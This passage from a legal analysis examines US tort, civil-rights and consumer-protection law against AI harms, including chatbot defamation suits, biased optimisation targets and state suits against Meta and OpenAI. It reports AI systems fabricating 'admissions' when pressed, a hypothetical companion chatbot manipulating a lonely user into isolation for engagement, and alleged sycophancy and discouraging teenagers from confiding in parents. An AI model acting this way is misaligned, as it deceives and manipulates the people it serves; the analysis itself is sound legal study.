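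Some of Starbuck's allegations may fail at the next stage. He relied partly on a Google chatbot's "admission" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users to show publication. He cited another "admission", that Google had engineered the chatbot to harm people its executives disliked, as evidence of malice. Adams was willing to assume both might be true. But a model that guesses when it lacks information can invent a precise number of users, or a conspiracy, when someone presses it for one.

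Starbuck's better evidence of malice is his complaints to Google. He alleges that he wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them, he could argue that Google knowingly let them continue. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, similarly alleges in an Illinois case that Google's AI Overviews kept describing him as a prisoner serving a life sentence after he told the company this was wrong. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

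Complaining is less likely to help with subtler errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes suits against Google and X by Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. He settled without admitting fraud. The companies' chatbots allegedly reported that a court had found him responsible for fraud, when it had found only that he failed to register the sale. The blog counts the suits as the eighth and ninth American libel claims over AI output. Google and X could argue that the summaries were close enough to the truth, a defense newspapers often use.

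### Manipulation without a false statement

Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot to keep people talking. One lonely man talks for longer when the chatbot sympathises with his reluctance to go out, so it learns to do that. It reminds him, accurately, that his friends cancelled last time, and agrees that parties are tiring. A year later he has lost touch with most of his friends, but he has no diagnosable illness and has given the app a five-star rating.

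A person manipulated by an AI system has very little recourse under American law. Torts protect particular interests, such as a person's body, property, reputation and privacy, and judges normally treat an adult's choices as his own even if someone talked him into them. It is also not obviously wrong for software to adapt to what works on him, since the same technique could persuade him to take up running. He would also have to prove what he would have done without the manipulation. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI, which avoids the need to fit it into a tort.

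A chatbot's sympathy and selective reminders are hard to challenge as fraud because they are not false statements. If the chatbot told a user it would be lonely without him, his lawyer could call that a lie about its feelings, but the company would reply that he knew he was talking to software. He would also need to show a loss that fraud law recognises, usually a financial one.

Undue influence is a closer fit because it can cover pressure without lies. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), two school officials went to the home of a teacher who had just been arrested and questioned and had not slept for 40 hours. They told him to resign at once or face public dismissal. A California appeals court held that he had not adequately claimed fraud or duress, but it allowed him to argue that the officials had overcome his will. It listed warning signs such as an unusual time or place,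 insistence on an immediate decision, and the absence of independent advisers. A chatbot urging a distressed user to buy something at three in the morning could show several of these signs.

The usual remedy, however, is to cancel a transaction. If the chatbot had pressed the lonely man into an expensive annual subscription, a court might order a refund, but it could not give him back a year of evenings spent at home. If a chatbot talked someone into resigning, undoing the resignation would generally be unfair to an employer who knew nothing about the pressure.

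Privacy torts address how a company learned where someone was vulnerable. Intrusion upon seclusion covers highly offensive, intentional prying into private matters. In *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim over Facebook's tracking of people's browsing after they had logged out. This claim is harder to make against a companion app because its users volunteer their secrets. Even if the lonely man won, he would recover for the collection of his data, and a company could steer him just as effectively using only what he had freely told it.

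### Which intangible harms federal courts will hear

A plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Lost money and physical injury easily qualify. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that an intangible injury must be closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or intrusion on privacy.

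TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked matches on their credit reports. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert. He sued for himself and 8,184 other people under a federal statute that requires reasonable care over accuracy. TransUnion had sent 1,853 of these people's reports to potential lenders and other businesses. The Court held that this group had standing to sue because their injury resembled defamation, even though the alerts were misleading rather than literally false. TransUnion had not sent out the alerts in the other 6,332 people's files during the relevant period. The Court held by five votes to four that this second group could not claim damages over the inaccurate alerts, comparing them to the subject of an insulting letter that its writer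 kept in a desk drawer.

Like the 1,853 class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the job applicant would have standing because the false information reached someone else, in this case an employer who got the false criminal record from the chatbot. If only the applicant had seen it, the case would look more like that opinion's example of a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer, even if the model would probably repeat the claim to anyone who asked. Wolf River would easily have standing because it lost contracts.

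The lonely man's position is weaker. His subscription fee might count as a concrete loss if he could show that the manipulation made him subscribe. Otherwise, he would have to compare his lost friendships to a traditional injury, and the closest ones each differ from his in an important way. Some federal courts would deny him standing for that reason. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit denied standing to a man whose debt collector had passed his details to a mailing company, because disclosure to one vendor lacked the publicity that the traditional privacy tort requires. A manipulation claim modeled on fraud would face the same objection if it involved no false statement. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left open whether emotional harm alone could be enough for standing.

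Congress could not solve this just by giving manipulated users a right to sue. The people in *TransUnion* had a statutory right, and most of them still lost. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, and several of the suits over AI output are in state court. The lonely man could file there too, but he would still need a state law that made the company's conduct a legal wrong.

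## When is a biased optimisation target unlawful discrimination?

When screening software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant usually has no physical injury or false statement to complain about, but civil rights statutes can still make the rejection unlawful. In employment and housing, they can do so even when nobody meant to discriminate, so they suit harm from a badly chosen target better than most tort law does. However, they cover only certain decisions and groups, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules against unintentional discrimination, which matter most here.

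### Two meanings of "proxy"

In discrimination law, a "proxy" is usually an input that stands in for a protected trait. A hiring program that isn't given applicants' race can still sort them by race using zip codes or the names of historically Black colleges. A proxy goal, by contrast, is what the system learns to predict or maximise. It can disadvantage a group even if the inputs are accurate and none of them reveals race. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for errors of this kind.

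Removing zip code from a model's inputs does not correct a target that understates one group's needs. The developer has to change the target, or at least work around it.

### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, along with their medical and insurance records. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the next year. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

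At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of poorer access to care and worse experiences with doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

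To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three excluded race and differed only in what they predicted. The table shows what share of each outcome the top-scoring 3 percent of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Target | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
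|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black. The paper's best-known figure for that share, 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. None of the retrained models produced a share close to that.

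The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The inputs and training process stayed the same, but a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Later work supports this explanation but shows that choosing a better target can be difficult. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examined a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed someone with diabetes. The model underestimated everyone's risk, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have seen a doctor and received a diagnosis. A count of recorded chronic conditions could understate these patients' illness for the same reason.

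Developers who have only cost data can still reduce bias. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisited the health-cost example and found that leaving out some predictors can make a cost-trained model both fairer and better at identifying sick patients. This can happen because some information mainly helps a model predict spending. Checking for a biased target may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method that identified the least biased of the three targets using 1,024 patients' records, about 3 percent of those available. A large developer would find it hard to argue that such a check was impractical.

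### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. A patient would probably lose such a claim over the health-cost algorithm, because nobody appears to have chosen the cost target to disadvantage Black patients. Keeping the target after learning about the bias would not necessarily change that. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that has influenced how courts read civil rights statutes, the Supreme Court required proof that officials acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

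A disparate impact claim does not require intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them had been doing well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Duke Power used something easy to measure in place of the ability to do the work, much as developers do when they choose a proxy goal.

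Impact claims usually have three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The defendant justifies the practice. In a race or sex discrimination case, an employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose and that the defendant refused to adopt.

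### A different target as the alternative

Even if a statute let a Black patient bring an impact claim over the hospital program, a disparity would be hard to show. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the group that the original algorithm selected automatically, but only about 12 percent of the records studied. They were therefore roughly 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be in that group, and selection rates alone would show no disadvantage. The disparity appears when equally sick patients are compared, so the patient's lawyer would have to persuade the court that medical need was the right basis for comparison.

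The hospital could justify the cost target by arguing that the program exists partly to save money and that the most expensive patients offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the target was reasonable on its face, and it was standard in the industry.

The patient can use the table to answer this argument. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on some other kinds of care. The model trained on avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for 21.5 percent of those costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the model trained on total costs. Black patients made up 21.0 percent of the group it selected, compared with 14.1 percent under the total-cost model. On these figures, even a hospital that cared only about avoidable spending would have done better with the less discriminatory target. The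 hospital could reply that none of the models predicted which patients the program would help, but that objection applies equally to the target the hospital chose.

In practice, the patient probably could not make this argument in court. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue under it for disparate impact. The Affordable Care Act also bans discrimination in health care, but many courts have applied the same limit to race claims under it.

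A 2024 federal rule under that Act required hospitals to look for decision tools with inputs that measure race or other protected traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The health-cost algorithm had no input for race, so a hospital that checked only the inputs would have missed its bias, though the rule's general ban on discrimination might still have covered the algorithm.

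### *Mobley v. Workday*

Employment law gives private plaintiffs a better chance. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which employers use to collect and screen applications. He says he was rejected for all of them. One job had requirements that matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

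Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that the federal statutes did not cover it because it only sold software. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be liable as an agent.

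Lin reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, whether the company uses people or software to do the work. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and rejected everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program would have taken no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

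She also asked Workday about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the employer did not know and the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting Workday wanted a discriminatory result. Mobley's impact claims, which survived, involve both kinds of proxy. He alleges that the software can infer race from a person's college, and that one tool learns which candidates an employer has disfavoured and recommends fewer people like them. If he is right about that tool, its target is the employer's past preferences, which are a poor substitute for an applicant's ability.

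The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other people who might join his age claim. The group covers applicants aged 40 and over whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but not recommended. Lin held that they shared a central question, whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants, but she did not decide it. At this preliminary stage, a plaintiff needs little more than plausible allegations. Integral Recruiting, a consultancy, notes that the court extended the group in July 2025 to people processed by HiredScore, another set of Workday tools.

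Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period, and warned that the case could have hundreds of millions of plaintiffs. But people have to opt in to this kind of case, and just over 15,000 had done so by November 2026.

Lin has ruled on several other issues since:

- In March 2026, she held that older job applicants can bring impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, according to HR Dive (2026). The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that only existing employees can, so this ruling could be vulnerable on appeal.
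- In June 2026, she held that California law could cover out-of-state applicants because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify broader classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. This argument is serious because, if customers' choices explain most of the disparity,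 Workday looks more like the spreadsheet maker, and thousands of applicants may have little in common.

Workday also says that it made none of the hiring decisions. The hospital study is a reason not to rely too heavily on human review, although the setting was different. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if they had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores and 26.9 percent if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

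The age claim has a weakness that a race claim would not. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older workers by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court said that this defense does not depend on whether the employer had a less discriminatory way to achieve its goal. So even if Mobley's lawyers found a fairer target that worked just as well, that alone would not defeat Workday's defense to the age claim.

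A plaintiff who won would also receive limited money. In an impact case under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, a plaintiff can obtain lost pay and a court order, but not punitive damages or damages for distress. The age statute generally does not compensate for distress either. An applicant who became depressed after 100 automated rejections could therefore win an impact case and receive nothing for the depression. A court order to change the software could matter more than the money and may be easier to seek. Lin noted that applicants can have standing to seek one if they had to compete on unequal terms and plan to apply again, even if they cannot show they would have got a job.

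### *Louis v. SafeRent*

A lawsuit under housing law has already led to a settlement that restricts a scoring system. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who used a government housing voucher, was refused an apartment after SafeRent Solutions gave her a low tenant score. Her lawsuit alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for the public agency that would pay much of her rent. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to use vouchers and to have low credit scores, so the suit alleged that the score had a disparate impact on them.

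The complaint was partly about the choice of target. Landlords want to know whether they will receive the rent, and a person's record of repaying credit cards is a weak guide to that when a housing authority pays most of the rent.

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords made the decisions. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley allowed the fair housing claims to proceed. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million, including legal fees. It also agreed that for five years it would score applicants who use housing vouchers only if independent experts had validated the score.

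That second promise changed how the product worked, which a damages award alone would not have required. But SafeRent could still score other renters using the same target. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether the score was discriminatory or what a lawful alternative would have looked like.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC's guidance on applying the doctrine to hiring algorithms was also deleted. In September 2025, the EEOC told staff to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of the month.

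Other agencies then began changing their rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its regulations against disparate impact in programs that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs already could not enforce those regulations because of *Sandoval*, so after the repeal nobody could. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its lending rules, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact regulation.

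The president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so workers and tenants can still sue over disparate impact. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test for race and sex discrimination at work into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A worker normally has to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing.

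Losing federal agencies' support still hurts private plaintiffs, because an agency can demand a company's records before anyone files a lawsuit and an applicant cannot. Agencies' views can also influence judges. In her March 2026 ruling, Lin found the EEOC's longstanding view that the age statute protects applicants persuasive, and a future court might give that view less weight if the agency abandoned it.

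Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, expected the order to lead to fewer federal cases and more claims by state agencies and private plaintiffs. States have taken up some of the enforcement. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts' attorney general. One was that its lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. New Jersey adopted detailed impact rules in December 2025, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a law specifically about high-risk AI systems. If courts accept Lin's view of California law, the state's statute could protect applicants across the country from companies based there, but people who apply to companies elsewhere may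 have much weaker protection.

### Who remains unprotected

The strongest federal protections apply to decisions about jobs, housing and credit, which a social media feed or general-purpose chatbot usually does not make. Suppose a chatbot trained on approval ratings gave worse medical advice to people who wrote in African American English, because few of them had rated its answers. The federal law on public accommodations might not apply, because it was written for places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. The 1866 statute on racial equality in contracts could apply to a paid subscription, but it requires intentional discrimination. Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024), in *Safeguarding human values*, considered five hypothetical harms from generative AI and judged that the company was unlikely to be liable under civil rights law for any of them. A platform's algorithms can fall under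 civil rights law, as in the housing advertisement case that Meta settled with the Justice Department in 2022, but that case concerned access to housing.

Some people harmed by a bad target do not belong to a protected group. In one of Cheong and colleagues' scenarios, only wealthy public schools can afford AI-assisted teaching. Poverty is not a protected trait under the main federal statutes. Neither is using a housing voucher, so Louis's federal claim had to rely on race. A hiring model that rejected everyone with an unusual career path could be inaccurate and harsh without unlawfully discriminating.

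Developers may also fall outside statutes that apply to their customers. Lin's agency theory helps plaintiffs only when an employer has delegated a decision, and other judges may read similar statutes differently. In the same month that Kelley let Louis's claims proceed, a federal judge in Connecticut ruled after a trial that the Fair Housing Act did not make a tenant-screening company liable for a criminal-record tool, because landlords chose the criteria and made the decisions. The maker of the health-cost algorithm would have been even harder to sue under Title VI, which applies to organisations that receive federal money but usually not to their software suppliers.

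The most common obstacle may be that victims cannot see the data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target together with patients' health records, which they describe as a rare opportunity. A patient left out of the program would not have known that healthier people got in because their predicted costs were higher. Doctors were not well placed to notice either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see a system's alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge its performance across a population.

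Mobley had the times of his rejection emails, but not the scores behind them. Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined his age claim. Workday's systems hold the records that could settle this, but its contracts generally bar it from viewing applicants' personal data without a customer's consent or a court order.

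## What can consumer protection law reach that tort cannot?

A state attorney general can demand a company's records before suing it, and does not need a victim who has worked out what the software did to them. This makes consumer protection law useful against harms that victims cannot see, or that are spread thinly over many people. The main federal statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and private individuals cannot sue under it. Every state has a similar statute that its attorney general can enforce, and consumers can usually sue under the state statutes too.

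In a government suit, the company's duty comes from the statute, so the limits on negligence claims for distress and pure economic loss do not apply.

### Deception

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was hurt. If a company aims a claim at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand it.

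Ranking a feed by predicted replies is deceptive only if the company says something misleading about it or leaves out something important. There would be a good deception case against a platform that told parents it designed its teenage feed around well-being when it had actually tuned the feed to increase viewing time. A promise to show "what matters most to you" would make a weaker case, because a court might treat it as puffery, a boast too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

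### Unfairness

An unfair practice does not have to involve a misleading statement. In a policy letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) set out a three-part test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994 as 15 U.S.C. 45(n):

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

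Research on proxy goals is more useful under this test than in a tort claim, because the test concerns consumers as a group and does not require proof that a feed made any one person ill. According to a footnote in the letter, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial.

Whether people can avoid the injury depends on the product and the user. An adult who dislikes X's ranked feed can switch to a chronological one, but a child who keeps waking up to check notifications has less control. The FTC regards undue influence over susceptible people as an obstacle to free choice, and gives the example of sellers who promote fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. The model that Williams and colleagues trained would be a clearer case of unavoidable injury than most feeds, because the vulnerable users it singled out could not have known that it treated everyone else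 differently.

On the third part of the test, a company would argue that people like engaging products. Users in OpenAI's A/B test appeared to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, and engagement pays for services that many people use for free. But a high rating is poor evidence of benefit if the flattery also makes people less willing to mend a quarrel, as Cheng and colleagues found. The FTC could also argue that a different target would preserve most of the benefits, citing the field experiment in which alternative rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. The agency would still have to weigh the remedy's drawbacks, including any reduction in the incentive to innovate.

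### Does emotional harm count?

In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair." The agency had reason to be cautious. According to a 2003 FTC speech, it had alarmed Congress during part of the 1970s by using its unfairness power against whatever it thought violated public policy. One of its proposals would have restricted television advertising to young children.

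The letter could cover psychological harm in two ways. It says that unwarranted health risks can make a practice unfair, so the FTC could treat a teenager's depression as an illness instead of an emotional reaction. A footnote adds that emotional effects might count "in an extreme case" where tangible injury was also clear, and compares this to the federal ban on debt collectors' harassing late-night calls.

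Congress did not mention emotional harm in the 1994 statute, although the Senate committee's report repeated that such harm alone should not make a practice unfair. The FTC has since gone further. In December 2022 it alleged that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had acted unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default for children, exposing them to bullying, threats and harassment. Epic settled and agreed to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers.

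A settlement does not establish that the FTC's interpretation is right. A month before the Epic case, TechFreedom's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), a submission from an advocacy group wary of broad FTC powers, observed that the agency had "very rarely actually litigated" theories of subjective harm. It did litigate one against the medical laboratory LabMD, and decided in 2016 that exposing patients' sensitive records was a substantial injury even without financial loss. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that the statute covered such intangible harm, and later threw out the FTC's order on the separate ground that it was too vague. The agency's position therefore goes further than the case law, and a claim based only on a feed making adults angrier would still be risky.

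### *State of New Mexico v. Meta*

New Mexico won $375 million from Meta without having to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. The state sued in December 2023 under its Unfair Practices Act, over child sexual exploitation and harm to teenagers' mental health on Meta's platforms. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the act by making false or misleading statements. According to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the jury also found that Meta had violated it through "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerabilities and inexperience.

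The statute allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the size of the award depended on how many violations the jurors counted. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records their instruction, which was to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of its alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. The jury found 37,500 violations on each of the two counts, MLex reported, for a total of 75,000, and imposed the maximum penalty for each violation.

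According to Quartz, a juror told a local newspaper that 37,500 was the jury's estimate of how many teenagers might have been affected. That is about a fifth of the 195,453 teenagers who used Instagram in New Mexico each month in early 2024. The state had asked for roughly $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users.

Kaley had to open her medical history to Meta in the Los Angeles trial, but New Mexico did not have to name an injured child or establish a duty of care. It did have to prove that Meta acted wilfully, and the jury had to estimate how many teenagers would have stayed away if they had known more. That estimate is hard to check because nobody can observe what thousands of teenagers would have done. But it is much easier to connect a misleading statement to a decision to use an app than to depression.

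This way of counting can produce very large penalties, as a second New Mexico case shows. In October 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury had found about 43.9 million violations, more than 20 for every resident of the state. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion, but Mathew reduced it to about $570 a violation. Meta's lawyer argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. That objection would usually defeat a private fraud suit, but here it may be more useful to Meta in supporting its other argument, that the penalty is an unconstitutionally excessive fine. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said Meta had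 signalled that it would appeal.

The teenagers and Facebook users get none of this money directly. Torrez said the state constitution reserves penalties under the Unfair Practices Act for school construction and other capital projects.

### What the New Mexico judge refused to change

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the child safety case without a jury in May 2026. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Governments have used this old doctrine against polluters, and Meta itself compared its platforms to a factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison in his judgment of 6 August, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

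The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other social media companies had contributed to the harm. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million.

One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Biedscheid found the analysis reasonable and thought Meta's experts had considered too little of the evidence. But Ward's estimate relied on a 2023 survey of students and adjusted only for the other influences the survey recorded. If unhappy teenagers use social media more, for reasons the survey missed, the true figure could be much lower.

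The evidence about proxy goals was stronger. Meta's own researchers wrote in June 2023 that the ranking of teenagers' feeds was "especially driven by engagement terms." Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could instead optimise for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, or ask users more often what they valued. The judge found that Meta designed features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers.

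He then ordered Meta to do the following in New Mexico for five years:

- Stop most push notifications to under-18s between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- Hide "like" counts from under-18s unless a parent agrees to show them.
- Limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day.
- Prevent under-18s from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots.

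But he did not order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms. He had rejected Section 230 as a defense to the nuisance claim because the claim was about design, but he concluded that ordering Meta to change how the algorithms displayed posts would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also called the state's proposals for the algorithms vague and aspirational, and worried that restricting features used across the industry could cripple Meta while competitors outside the lawsuit kept them.

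Meta therefore lost partly because of what it optimised for, but it may continue to optimise for it. The state might have done somewhat better with a more precise request, such as asking Meta to stop using predicted time spent to rank teenagers' feeds. An auditor could check compliance with that request. It would answer the objection about vagueness, but not the ones about free speech and competitors.

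ABC News reported in July that Meta would appeal the jury's verdict. If Meta appeals the judgment and posts a bond, the five-year period will pause until the appeal ends. In a presentation, Torrez's New Mexico Department of Justice asked the state legislature to pass a social media safety bill and overhaul the consumer protection laws the department won under.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

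On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and that its advertisements presented ChatGPT as a reliable help with farming, car repairs and health care without disclosing that it could be wrong. Altman had promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket."

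OpenAI will probably call that last statement puffery, and a court may agree. The assurance to parents is more specific, and Florida can test it against what OpenAI knew. OpenAI can also point to its warnings about errors, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit. The warnings may help less here, because a warning inside the app may not correct the impression left by an advertisement.

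In its complaint, Florida presents sycophancy both as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable and as a way of keeping users. The suit cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" around ten times as often as "no" (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). That ratio proves little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer. The state also alleges that ChatGPT's memory of personal details, which was on by default, led people to use it more by simulating a personal connection. It argues that OpenAI built the chatbot to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*).

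According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida is asking the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. The state is also asking the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The statements they call misleading include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating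 users and making them dependent.

Most of the harms in these suits are physical or could lead to physical injury, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. The states also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average that low is reassuring about most teenagers, but a small number could still be heavily dependent.

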